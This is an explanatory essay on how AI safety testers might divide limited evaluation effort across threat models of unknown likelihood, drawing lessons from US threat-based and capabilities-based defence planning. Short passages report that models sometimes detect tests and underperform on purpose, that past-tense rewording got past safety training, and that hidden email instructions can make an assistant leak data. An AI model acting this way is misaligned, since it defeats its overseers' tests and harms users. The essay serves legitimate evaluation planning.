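# Dividing AI Safety Evaluation Effort Across Threat Models of Unknown Likelihood

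## Dividing evaluation effort without known likelihoods

AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, things that would cause serious harm. Developers test their models before release and sometimes afterwards, and government institutes and private testing groups run their own tests. They worry about harms ranging from help with cyberattacks and biological weapons to systems escaping their operators' control. No team has the people or the time to test thoroughly for all of these harms, so someone has to decide how much effort to spend on each, even though nobody knows how likely most of them are.

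### What testers do and what they run short of

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any systematic assessment of what a model can do, where it is vulnerable and what effects it might have. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make the system fail or cause harm. Red-teamers can change their approach as they go, which a benchmark does not allow.

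Before testers can attack an AI system, they need a threat model, which describes how the system could lead to harm, including who or what would cause it, by what steps, and with what damage. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an AI office assistant that can read and send a company's email. An attacker hides instructions in a message, and the assistant follows them and sends the company's private data to the attacker.

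CSET compares an AI tester to a bank that hires a team to break into its own vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears a con artist who will talk an employee into opening the door. Lockpicks don't help the team trick an employee, so the bank learns about the threat it equipped the team for and little about the other. AI testing has the same limitation. Planting hidden instructions in an AI assistant's email will not show whether the assistant might wreck a company's servers with no attacker involved.

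Evaluation effort includes staff time, expert time, computing, money and access to the model, and access can be the scarcest. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that testers and developers have published. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had three weeks to test OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later that year. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026. None of these periods is long, though the figures don't establish a trend because the groups were doing different jobs.

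Some questions are also far more expensive to answer than others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether large language models help beginners with laboratory biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The trial took eight weeks and 153 participants. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) rate red-teaming and trials like this as the most comprehensive evidence available. They use benchmarks instead because these methods are expensive, apply to one model at a time and produce results that soon go out of date.

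### What a team gets for its effort

Testing reduces harm only if the results change what somebody does, for example by leading a developer to delay a release, cancel it, or add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing beforehand could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added these safeguards even though the tests had not shown that the models were dangerous.

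The laboratory trial is a less clear case. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict its outcome. Their median predictions were that 27% of beginners with language models and 12% of those with only the internet would finish the three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference well within chance. When 65 of the forecasters answered again, their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them did not change their estimates.

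Much of the value of running a trial comes from the chance that its result will change a decision. It is hard to name a release decision that would differ between 0.3% and 0.2%, but nobody knew the result in advance. The same forecasters said their median would be 0.7% if a later trial showed a fivefold advantage for the language-model group, and a developer might well add safeguards in response.

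Clean results are also weaker evidence when the harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a benchmark of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. That result cuts the odds that the model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, rather than 0.5%, by a factor of about 14. It cuts the odds of a 0.1% rate, rather than 0.05%, by less than a quarter. These rates are shares of prompts, not chances of catastrophe, and the calculation assumes roughly independent trials. A red team that nearly always breaks an unsafe model and seldom breaks a safe one learns much more from each attempt.

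### Known risk, disputed probability and deep uncertainty

People usually compare harms by expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. How useful this comparison is depends on where the probability comes from.

In some fields, a harm is a known risk because its likelihood can be estimated by counting cases. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new drug that might damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how it harms a patient, and a trial can count how often this drug, at this dose, causes it. Aviation is similar enough that American regulators can set a numerical limit. Murray and colleagues note that failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

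A probability is disputed when experts give different estimates of it. When Parry and colleagues first asked about the 2028 outbreak, they defined it precisely, as an event with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers still ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold spread. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial result, so the narrowing cannot be attributed to the trial result alone.

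Deep uncertainty means that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* extends the term to cases where they cannot agree on how the system works or how to value the results. The line between deep uncertainty and a disputed probability is not sharp, but in practice it depends on whether obtainable evidence would bring the estimates closer together. When a probability is disputed, a planner can try each expert's estimate and see whether the best plan changes. Under deep uncertainty, the planner has no range of estimates that everyone accepts, or has one so wide that this test does not show which plan is best.

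The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 about events that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to. Carpenter and colleagues argue that frontier AI is even harder to assess because nobody can complete the list. That seems too strong for a disease outbreak, since forecasters had no trouble understanding a question about one. It is more persuasive for loss of control, where people disagree about how it would happen as well as how likely it is.

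### Why AI harms lack base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in the past. Insurers and safety engineers start from base rates, but AI testers mostly have none they can use.

There are few cases to count. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that the obvious substitute, testing each step of a scenario in near-real conditions, is intractable. Murray and colleagues allow a partial exception for biological attacks, because the lack of them in recent years at least puts a ceiling on that risk. The records that exist are patchy. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found that public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's part in an incident, even where other sources confirm it. They also expect the comparison group, attacks made without AI,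 to disappear as attackers build AI into their ordinary work.

The models change faster than anyone can gather a record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters, most of whom expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched one by April 2025. The same problem applies to reassuring results. The laboratory trial found no benefit from the language models of summer 2025, but that result applies only to those models.

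Unlike worn engine parts, attackers also adapt. A person who wants a forbidden answer can keep rewording the request, and Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. In loss-of-control threat models, the system under test may itself adapt. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, and in some experiments they have performed below their ability when tested. A failure rate measured in testing may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in real use.

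Safeguards also change the probability of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell back to 0.4% if, in addition, developers blocked attempts to get round their models' restrictions and the law made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. These figures are expert judgements, not measurements, but they illustrate a difficulty for planning tests. The probability of harm depends on what developers and governments do about it, which depends partly on what testers find, so a team's tests will help to change the probability it needs to plan them.

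Jackson and colleagues list prioritizing evaluation resources among the tasks that current risk assessment methods cannot support. Murray and colleagues, who are more hopeful, break a scenario into steps, ask experts to estimate each one, and look for the steps where further evaluation would remove the most uncertainty. That is a sensible way to spend a testing budget if the estimates are accurate. Murray and colleagues' extensive trials of the method are in cyber offence, which has more history to draw on than biological weapons or loss of control. Elsewhere the method would still produce numbers, but they might differ as widely as the outbreak forecasts did.

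### A team with 60 staff-weeks

Suppose a team has three threat models to cover and 60 staff-weeks to divide among them, where a staff-week is one person's work for a week. All the numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Threat model | Probability | Severity | Expected loss with no testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack assistance | 0.10 | 10 | 1 |
| Biological-weapons assistance | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
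| Loss of control | 0.0001 to 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.1 to 50 |

Severity is in the same arbitrary units for all three. The probability is the chance that the harm happens if the team does no testing.

Effort of *x* staff-weeks on one threat model finds the dangerous flaw behind it with probability 1 − exp(−*x*/20), where exp(−*x*/20) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*x*/20. The formula amounts to assuming that every week of work has the same chance, about 5%, of finding a flaw that the earlier weeks missed. Suppose also that the developer fixes whatever the team finds. The harm then remains possible only where the team missed the flaw, and with *p* for probability and *L* for severity,

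remaining expected loss = sum of *p* × *L* × exp(−*x*/20) over the three threat models.

Effort has diminishing returns under this formula. A team that spends 20 weeks on one threat model finds the flaw 63% of the time, compared with 86% for 40 weeks and 95% for all 60. The last 20 weeks add fewer than nine percentage points because later work helps only if all the earlier work missed the flaw. In real testing, a team may spend its first month building equipment and find nothing, and a single test may give evidence about several threats, but the simple formula is enough to show the problem.

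If the team splits its time evenly, with 20 weeks for each threat model, each expected loss falls to exp(−1), or about 0.368, of its original size. The total remaining loss is (1 + 1 + 0.1) × 0.368, or 0.77, if loss of control is at its lowest probability, and (1 + 1 + 50) × 0.368, or 19.1, if it is at its highest. The remaining loss is about 25 times larger in the second case, even though the team does the same work in both.

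Everything here depends on the developer acting. If it fixed only half of the flaws that the team found, the 0.77 would become 1.44.

Cyberattacks and biological weapons together contribute 0.74 to the remaining expected loss. Loss of control adds either 0.04 or 18.4, depending on which probability is right. At a probability of 0.001, which is well inside the range, it would have the same expected loss as each of the other two. So the team cannot tell whether loss of control is the smallest of the three expected losses or nearly all of the total. If the team knew the probability, it could calculate the best way to divide its 60 weeks.

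The table is also based on the assumption that named threats are the right things to list. The team could instead list abilities, such as writing working attack code, carrying out a long plan unaided or deceiving a supervisor, any of which might matter to more than one threat. Defence planners have long debated a similar choice between threat-based planning, which prepares for a few named adversaries, and capabilities-based planning, which prepares for a wide range of circumstances.

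Whichever unit the team picks, it still has to decide how to divide its effort among the units. It could use its best estimates of probability and severity, even if they are very uncertain, or it could reserve some weeks for a severe harm regardless of its estimated probability. In the example, the team has to decide how many of its 60 weeks to spend on loss of control when the probability could be 0.0001 or 0.05.

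## Threat-based planning and the two-war standard

The US Department of Defense relied on threat-based planning for about forty years to decide how large its forces should be. Planners wrote detailed scenarios of war with named adversaries and worked out the forces needed to meet them. Later wars and government audits give some evidence of how well the method worked.

### From a named enemy to a number of troops

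A threat-based planner starts by naming an enemy, then sets a requirement to counter each of its strengths. *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process* (Mazarr, Best and colleagues, 2019) uses North Korea as an example. North Korea has large special forces, so the United States and South Korea need to defend bases and ports, watch the coast, and have air defences that can stop troops arriving by air.

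The planner then describes the war in a point scenario, a single set of fixed assumptions about the enemy, timing, place and forces. The scenario specifies how much warning the United States gets, the days on which deployment and fighting begin, and each side's order of battle (the list of units it brings).

GAO's *Force Structure* (1999), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes how the Army calculated its need for support troops in the 1990s. Pentagon guidance set the number of combat units. Every two years the Army simulated the planned wars on a series of models, which estimated how many transport, supply, engineering and other support troops those combat units would need. Army staff then matched existing units to these requirements until they ran out of units, and the unmet requirements were the shortfall.

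Planners don't do this calculation for most other military missions. They treat these as "lesser and included" cases and assume that a force big enough for the main scenario can handle them too.

### Why it worked against the Soviet Union

In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, the RAND analyst Paul Davis calls this the bounding-threat method. He traces it to Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, and says it lasted nearly four decades. Planners picked a threat at the outer limit of what the forces might face, described it in one or two point scenarios, and used those scenarios as the requirement.

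Davis calls the method "a trick", though one that served reasonably well for many years. The secretaries who used it knew that their forces would do many things that the scenarios left out. He thinks the method worked because the Soviet Union could challenge the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and in most parts of the world, so a force that could meet it had to be able to do a great deal.

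American planners also understood the Soviet Union fairly well. Davis describes it as highly averse to risk. He says the United States probably knew its war plans in outline, and he thinks an attack would have come with adequate warning.

The 1991 Gulf War is probably the best evidence for the bounding-threat method. The Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009) recalls that nobody mentioned Iraq when senators questioned Dick Cheney, the nominee for Secretary of Defense, in March 1989. Less than two years later Cheney was running a war against Iraq, and forces designed to fight the Soviet Union won it quickly. The editorial treats this as a failure of forecasting and a reason to buy broadly useful weapons, such as the F-117 stealth fighter, which came out of programmes from the late 1970s. But by the editorial's own account the Pentagon was planning against the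 Soviet threat in those years, so the F-117 supports the bounding-threat method just as well. Iraq was an easy test, though, because it fought a conventional war with tanks and aircraft.

### The 1993 Bottom-Up Review

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the Pentagon lost the threat it had used to decide the size of its forces. General Colin Powell, the country's most senior officer, had suggested in 1990 planning for two generic wars, one in the east and one in the west. Davis reports that Les Aspin, who became Secretary of Defense in 1993, rejected these as too abstract. Aspin's Bottom-Up Review, published that October, called for forces that could fight and win two major regional wars at nearly the same time. Planners used scenarios in which the enemies were Iraq and North Korea.

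The United States planned for two wars mainly for deterrence. If it could fight only one, a second enemy might attack while American forces were busy with the first. To meet the two-war standard, the review called for a force that included 10 active Army divisions, 15 National Guard combat brigades, 11 active aircraft carriers, 20 fighter wings and up to 184 bombers, according to GAO's *Bottom-Up Review* (1995).

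The budget also influenced these numbers. According to a history of the review in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Aspin and President Clinton announced deep spending cuts before studying how the cuts would affect the forces. The first analysis called for a larger force than the budget would cover. Aspin then proposed "win-hold-win", in which American forces would win one war while holding the line in another until reinforcements arrived. Critics attacked the idea, and he moved to the two-war standard. GAO reports that even then, the Pentagon expected to save $91 billion, against the President's target of $104 billion.

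Davis adds that planners in the 1990s assumed larger Iraqi and North Korean armies than seemed likely to exist. Assuming larger armies leaves some margin for surprise, but the calculation no longer shows how much force is needed against the named enemies, which was supposed to be the advantage of naming them.

### The argument that lesser cases are covered

The review also considered peacekeeping and smaller conflicts, but the two wars dominated the planning that followed. Davis says that people soon treated them as a new bounding threat, despite cautionary words in the review itself. The claim that a two-war force would cover everything else depends on four premises:

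1. The two wars are the most demanding thing the forces will face.
2. No smaller operation needs a kind of unit that the two wars do not need, or more units of any one kind.
3. Units on smaller operations can leave them in time for a big war.
4. The force really is large enough for the two wars.

It is hard even to define "most demanding". Davis compares the Soviet Union, hostile regional states and terrorists on measures including the size of their forces, how much warning they give, how predictable they are and how much they would gain from using weapons of mass destruction. Terrorists have by far the smallest forces, but he rates them as more troublesome on nearly every other measure. A force that could stop a Soviet invasion might still be bad at finding a few dozen terrorists in a city.

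A force sized for the main scenario can cover a smaller operation only if it has enough of every kind of unit the operation needs. It cannot cover a peacekeeping mission with a tenth of the troops if that mission needs more military police or interpreters than the war plan does. When several operations run at once, planners have to add up their needs for each kind of unit before making the comparison.

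*Reshaping the U.S. Military with a New Force Planning Construct* (2020), from the Washington think tank CNAS, has an example of each outcome. It treats North Korea and Iran as lesser cases for nuclear deterrence, which is reasonable, since a nuclear force that can deter Russia and China should be able to deter them too. It does not do so for conventional war. A force designed to fight China or Russia would have most of what it needed against North Korea, but a Korean war would also require large numbers of ground troops and some specialised munitions.

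### Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq

The United States had to use its two-war force for other things, but never to fight Iraq and North Korea at once, so nobody knows whether the force could have done that.

In *Ending the Ideology of the Offense, Part I* (2022), David Johnson, a retired Army colonel, describes the 1990s as a series of unplanned operations in Somalia, Haiti, Rwanda, Bosnia, Kosovo and elsewhere. Each was small next to a regional war, and the 1999 air campaign in Kosovo achieved its aim. The difficulty was their number. A military designed for conventional combat kept taking on other kinds of conflict while its budget fell, and it paid for them by cutting research on future weapons. The two-war force could cover any one of these operations, but the two-war calculation left out the cost of covering them all.

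Afghanistan and Iraq are worse for the lesser-cases argument. American forces overthrew both governments quickly, as a force built for regional war should, but they were poorly suited to the years of fighting insurgents that followed. The *Threats or Capabilities?* editorial lists Kosovo, the attacks of September 11, the Iraqi insurgency and the Taliban's revival as surprises that threat-based planners missed. Surprise alone doesn't refute the argument, since the method is meant to work without planners foreseeing every war.

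Mazarr and colleagues say that threat-based planners tend to concentrate on the fighting and neglect what is needed in peacetime and after a war. The Army's figures from the 1990s fit this description. Pentagon guidance divided each war into five phases, including stability after the fighting. In its 1998 force review, the Army counted the troops needed for only three phases, and it never tried to estimate the needs of the last phase. Civil affairs troops work with local people and governments, and about 97% of their positions were in the reserves. The Army expected most reserve units to need about 30 days after call-up before they could start moving.

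Threat-based planning was only partly to blame for what went wrong in Iraq. The Pentagon officially replaced it with capabilities-based planning in 2001, and critics at the time blamed the new method for neglecting ground troops. But forces take many years to build, so the Army that went into Iraq in 2003 was still largely a product of the two-war standard.

### What the Army's force reviews left out

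The remaining premises are that units can leave smaller operations in time and that the force is big enough for two wars. These are easier to check because the Army put numbers on them. Its 1998 review found that two wars would require 747,000 positions. The Army was short of 91,300 support positions, and it reduced this shortage on paper to about 72,500 by counting National Guard positions it planned to convert by 2005. GAO found that even these figures rested on several favourable assumptions.

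| What the Army assumed or counted | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| The enemy makes only limited use of chemical weapons | The Pentagon's 1997 defence review called chemical or biological attack a likely condition of future war |
| American forces can use ports and airfields at once | When the Army modelled a single war without this access, it needed more positions than for two wars with it |
| Troops on smaller operations can redeploy at once | A senior commander estimated that leaving Bosnia and redeploying would take 90 days |
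| Three of the five phases of each war | One regional commander wanted nearly 30,000 more support positions for the last two phases |
| The National Guard converts about 19,000 positions | The Army never carried out an earlier plan to convert 66,400 |

The Bosnia estimate is the strongest evidence against the lesser-cases argument. Troops tied up in a small operation for 90 days would miss the start of a war they are supposed to help win. GAO had explained in 1995 that such delays occur because the transport units a new war needs first also have to stay behind to move everyone else out of the peacekeeping operation. GAO also found that the Army had too few of some support units for even one regional war.

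In its 1996 review, the Army tested its assumptions against chemical attacks, closed ports and delayed redeployment, and found that each would require more support troops. Two years later, the Army dropped these tests because it had moved the staff to other work. The Pentagon also ran a war game, Nimble Dancer, to check the two-war plan. GAO noted in 2001 that the players considered pulling forces out of peace operations but did not test what would happen if the aircraft and ships to carry them were unavailable. In 2019, GAO was still criticising the Pentagon for not testing key assumptions.

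These shortfalls in the plan don't prove that the Army would have lost, and the requirement may have been too high in places. Using its models, the Army estimated that it would need about 177,000 support troops in the first 30 days of one of the wars, while the commander who would have fought it asked for about 37,500. The commander planned to bring in combat troops first and have much of their support follow. Such a large disagreement about one war, against a known enemy in a known place, suggests that a detailed scenario can make an estimate look more precise than it is.

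Threat-based planning doesn't require favourable assumptions, but Mazarr and colleagues explain why planners tend to keep them. Detailed scenarios are slow and expensive to produce and need the agreement of many offices, so planners become reluctant to reopen them. Over time, they start to treat an illustrative scenario as if it covered everything that might happen.

### The case for naming an enemy

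Johnson uses the example of the Army choosing the range of a new ground-based missile to show what planners lose without a named enemy. A missile that flies a thousand miles could reach Moscow from NATO territory, which Russia might see as a threat of nuclear attack. The same missile fired from Guam would fall into the Pacific before it reached China. The Army might need two missiles with different ranges, but it can only work this out if it knows whom it may have to fight and where. Without that knowledge, he argues, planners can only answer "longer range" and "more weapons".

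Naming an enemy also gives planners a benchmark. CNAS recommends one from the RAND analyst David Ochmanek: American forces should be able to destroy, in the first 72 hours, about 350 ships in a war with China or 2,500 armoured vehicles in a war with Russia. People can dispute these numbers and check whether a proposed force would meet them. GAO's staff could find a shortfall of 72,500 positions, and identify the assumptions that hid a larger one, because the Army had committed itself to particular wars. They would have had much less to check if the Army had only promised to be ready for anything.

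Davis accepts part of this. He says that serious planning needs concrete scenarios, and that people think harder about a problem that seems real. But he objects to depending on one or two fixed scenarios, and wants to replace them with a wide range of circumstances. He also thinks it is misleading to describe the dispute as planning for threats versus planning for capabilities, since everyone plans for threats of some sort.

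Naming enemies may also make it easier to win funding and public support. In 2009 General James Mattis suggested that the Pentagon may have lost some public support when it moved away from threat-based planning. By then Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, was turning back towards what he called "real threats". The editorial that reports this warned that he might neglect more distant dangers, and recommended combining the two methods.

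### The return to named adversaries

The Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy, published while Mattis was Secretary of Defense, made China and Russia its main priorities and ranked competition between states above terrorism. Planners had recently seen how quickly a list of threats can go out of date. According to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, the Pentagon's 2014 review described Russia as a possible partner as well as a threat. Russia then occupied Crimea, and the Islamic State group threatened Baghdad. Mazarr and colleagues say that recent efforts to size the force had addressed neither danger.

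The 2022 strategy narrowed the focus further by making China the "pacing threat", the rival against which the Pentagon measures its forces. Johnson, writing that August, wanted the Pentagon to return fully to threat-based planning. He thought capabilities-based planning had been unavoidable after the Cold War, when the United States had no comparable rival, but saw no reason to continue it once China and Russia were the obvious adversaries.

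In March 2025 the Pentagon reportedly named a "sole pacing scenario" in classified guidance, in which its forces had to stop China from quickly seizing Taiwan while also defending the United States. This is very close to a point scenario in the old sense. The strategy it published in January 2026 is vaguer. It puts defending the homeland first and deterring China second, and it does not mention Taiwan.

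The 2026 strategy keeps the idea of two wars but assigns the second to allies. If the United States were fighting China, for example, European countries would have to deal with a Russian attack. CSIS points out that the document does not discuss the size or structure of the force, although a classified version might. The 1993 review gave numbers and explained where they came from, but the public 2026 strategy contains almost nothing that an audit like GAO's could check.

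Some critics want to return to the two-war standard. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength*, from a conservative advocacy group, says the United States should build a force for two major regional wars and is not yet ready for one in the Indo-Pacific. The Stimson Center has nearly the opposite complaint, that the strategy claims to put the most serious threat first but still promises to deal with the lesser ones. It wants Washington to limit its commitments and accept more risk elsewhere.

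### When the method does well

Threat-based planning works best when one threat dominates, planners understand it well, and preparing for it also prepares them for most of the others. The Soviet Union came close to meeting all three conditions. Planners understood Iraq and North Korea fairly well as military opponents, but preparing to fight them did not prepare the Army for long occupations or for several peacekeeping missions at once.

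China is now the dominant military threat in American planning, and a force that could fight China would have much of what it needed against weaker states. Such a force may not cover the other missions in the 2026 strategy. CSIS notes that defending the homeland and the Western Hemisphere takes a different mix of ships and aircraft from a war in the Pacific. Those missions can also occupy ships that a Pacific war would require. In January 2026 the American naval force in the Caribbean made up about 38% of the Navy's strength at sea, and any of those ships would have had to reach the Pacific before it could help defend Taiwan.

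## Capabilities-based planning and the range of circumstances

Threat-based planning goes wrong when the actual war differs greatly from the scenario. Capabilities-based planning is an attempt to prepare for many possible wars on a budget that cannot cover them all. In 2002, a year after the Pentagon adopted it, the RAND analyst Paul Davis published a detailed account of how to do it.

### Davis's definition

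Davis defines capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges and circumstances, within an economic framework that requires choices.

Uncertainty comes first because Davis thinks planners tend to treat it as a nuisance and assume it away. For example, they may not know whether they will get an hour's warning of an attack or a week's, but if they plan only for a week, they hide that uncertainty.

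Because they plan for a wide range of circumstances, planners develop a general ability to deal with many problems, including some that nobody has described yet. Davis compares these planners to aircraft designers. A designer cannot know where a helicopter will fly, but a designer who has thought about mountains and deserts is more likely to build one that works at high altitude and survives a dust storm.

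Capabilities-based planning works within a budget, so planners cannot prepare for everything. Davis rejects what he calls a "blank-check policy" and expects planners to say which dangers they will cover less well.

Davis (2007) concedes in *Rethinking Defense Planning* that all this sounds like common sense, but says organisations find it hard to do. Strong-willed people think they already know what the next war will be. Budget cutters punish managers who admit to holding a reserve, and Congress fights to save programmes that the Pentagon wants to end.

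### From a list of worries to a choice

Davis starts with a long list of plausible conflicts, each little more than a name. His list for forces sent overseas has fifteen entries, including a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian threat to the Baltic states and an American attack on drug lords in Latin America. The list is meant to widen people's thinking, and he says it is not much use for analysis.

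He picks a few operational challenges from the list, which are difficult missions that a commander might have to carry out in several of the conflicts. He suggests seven, including halting an invasion quickly, destroying mobile missiles and stopping the killing in a small war. He leaves out anything the armed services will do without prompting. It would be silly, he says, for the Secretary of Defense to spend time urging the Air Force to win control of the air. He also insists on defining the challenges as missions rather than equipment, since owning aircraft does not guarantee that they can stop an invasion.

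Next he varies the assumptions behind each conflict. He sorts them into six groups:

- the political and military background, such as allies and warning time
- each side's aims and strategy
- the size and type of the forces
- how well those forces fight
- terrain and weather
- other assumptions in the model, such as how fast an army moves

The definition of success can vary too, because stopping an army early is much harder than stopping it eventually. All the combinations make up the scenario space. Davis argues that details like warning time often matter more than which country the war is in. Pentagon planners had assumed that a war in Korea and a war in the Persian Gulf were different enough to cover the range.

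He then scores each option across the scenario space to map where it succeeds, where it fails and where the result is doubtful. One of his examples is a proposed strike force that could deploy very quickly. He judges that without it, American ground troops would almost surely arrive too late, even against a fairly small enemy, unless they set out well before the war began. The strike force would give them a chance in many of those cases if they also had good allies or room to fall back. In one standard scenario, it might appear only to stop the enemy a little sooner.

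The last step is to choose a portfolio, meaning a mix of purchases that serves several aims at once. Davis illustrates this with a scorecard of invented numbers. He rates six purchases from 0 to 10 on their value in two classes of conflict, on managing the forces, and on reassuring allies and deterring enemies. He weights and adds the ratings, then divides by cost. A package of small bombs has a weighted total of 6.2 and an intelligence and communications package has 7.0, but the bombs rank far higher because they cost $50 million and the other package costs $2 billion. Dividing the gain over the existing force, which scores 5, by the cost would be more natural, but it gives the same order.

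Davis admits that nobody can set the weights rigorously, and he does not think estimated probabilities of war can settle how much of a capability is enough. Instead, he repeats the ranking using the weights of people who disagree, such as an official who cares most about being ready now and another who wants to modernise. He says it would be "embarrassing" not to fund the purchases that rank high for everyone. The scorecard helps less with a purchase that only one side values.

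### Stopping an army within 100 kilometres

Davis works through one operational challenge numerically. An army invades across open desert, and American aircraft and missiles have to stop it without help from ground troops. He sets a goal of halting it within 100 km, roughly the depth of Kuwait.

The result depends on five main variables: the enemy's average speed, the number of armoured vehicles that must be destroyed before the army stops, the delay before American forces can get past the air defences, the number of vehicles each "shooter" destroys per day, and the number of shooters present on the first day. A shooter is equivalent to one F-16 fighter, so a bomber or a ship's missiles can count as several.

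A simple formula shows how the variables fit together:

halt distance = *V* × (*T* + *Z* / (*K* × *N*))

Here *V* is the enemy's speed, *T* is the delay in days, *Z* is the number of vehicles to destroy, *K* is the number each shooter destroys per day and *N* is the number of shooters. The part in brackets is the number of days the army keeps moving. The formula leaves out the 12 shooters a day that Davis's model adds as reinforcements, so its distances are somewhat too long.

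Davis gives each of the five variables an easier and a harder value. With all five at their easier values, the formula gives a halt distance of 57 km. The table shows how this distance changes when one variable at a time takes its harder value.

| Variable | Easier value | Harder value | Halt distance with only this variable harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy speed | 35 km a day | 70 km a day | 114 km |
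| Vehicles to destroy | 1,000 | 3,000 | 101 km |
| Delay from air defences | 1 day | 5 days | 197 km |
| Vehicles destroyed per shooter per day | 8 | 4 | 79 km |
| Shooters on the first day | 200 | 100 | 79 km |

A five-day delay makes the plan fail whatever the other values are, because the army covers 175 km before anyone can attack it. A fast enemy is nearly as bad. More shooters can make up for fewer kills per shooter, and vice versa, because the formula multiplies the two. Two values for each of five variables make 32 combinations, and only three meet the goal by this formula. Davis's fuller analysis is a little more favourable. He calls the goal feasible but challenging, and finds that 100 shooters destroying four vehicles a day each can achieve it if the enemy is slow, the delay is one day and the army stops after losing 1,000 vehicles.

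Suppose a planner has only one scenario, with a slow enemy, 1,000 vehicles to destroy, a one-day delay and four kills per shooter per day. By the simple formula, 100 shooters stop the army at about 122 km and 200 stop it at 79 km, so the planner concludes that the country needs more aircraft. A second planner has the same scenario but with a five-day delay. Doubling the shooters then shortens the advance only from 262 km to 219 km, which is still far from the goal. This planner would look for weapons that can strike from beyond the air defences, or for a way to suppress the defences sooner. Both planners calculated correctly, but they reached different conclusions because each considered only one length of delay.

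A single scenario can also mislead planners about what makes an enemy strong. Davis points out that 1,000 vehicles could be 20% of a five-division army whose soldiers don't want to fight, or 50% of a two-division army whose soldiers do. A planner who counts only divisions would think the first army was much harder to stop.

He draws a wider lesson about what the Pentagon should buy. In the studies behind this example, an extra division or fighter wing usually mattered less than what American forces could do in the first few days. The standard scenarios had obscured this. But his results are for deserts in the Persian Gulf, and he says some of the variables would change in Korea.

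### Thirty scenarios and three test cases

Planners don't want to present a minister with thousands of results, so they look for a few cases that can represent the rest. Davis imagines an easy version in which planners have 30 scenarios that cover everything that might happen, and three possible forces to choose from. They score each force in each scenario and notice that the scenarios fall into three groups, according to how severely they test the forces. The planners can keep one scenario from each group as a test case and drop the other 27.

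He then warns that real scenarios rarely group so neatly. The groups depend on the planners' aims and on the forces they are comparing. For example, if someone proposes a fourth force that needs nearby airfields, a group of scenarios that looked alike may split into those with airfields and those without. Planners who take the details seriously soon have thousands or even millions of cases instead of 30.

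### Spanning sets

Davis's later answer was the spanning set, which he and two colleagues explained in a 2008 RAND monograph. It is a small set of test cases chosen so that passing them gives confidence across the scenario space. Analysts first work out which parts of the space call for different abilities. They then choose at least one specific case to represent each part, such as a war against no more than five divisions from a certain country after 14 days of usable warning. Senior officials consider the cost of doing well in each part and decide which parts to pursue.

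The monograph applies this to small non-nuclear strikes that a president might order anywhere in the world. Aircraft and cruise missiles can deal with many of the targets, but only ballistic missiles can arrive within an hour or so, and bombers are better against deep bunkers. The analysts chose three kinds of target (mobile missiles, a short meeting of terrorist leaders, and facilities for weapons of mass destruction) and gave each a favourable and an unfavourable version, making six cases.

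The terrorist meeting severely tests a weapon's speed but hardly tests whether it can get through air defences, while the weapons facility severely tests whether it can get through, destroy the target and spare people nearby. In the monograph's results, which use invented data, a submarine-launched missile solves the problem of the short meeting, but no option in the summary does better than existing forces against mobile missiles whose owner takes countermeasures. Planners who tested only the meeting would have bought the missile without learning about this gap.

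Davis, Shaver and Beck (2008), in *Improving Strategic Planning at the Department of Defense*, say that the Pentagon had not traditionally chosen its planning scenarios with this aim.

Davis (2016), in *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense*, argues that planners can't test only the worst case because no such case exists. A war that is worse in one way is usually easier in another. For example, an enemy that attacks with little warning has had less time to gather its forces.

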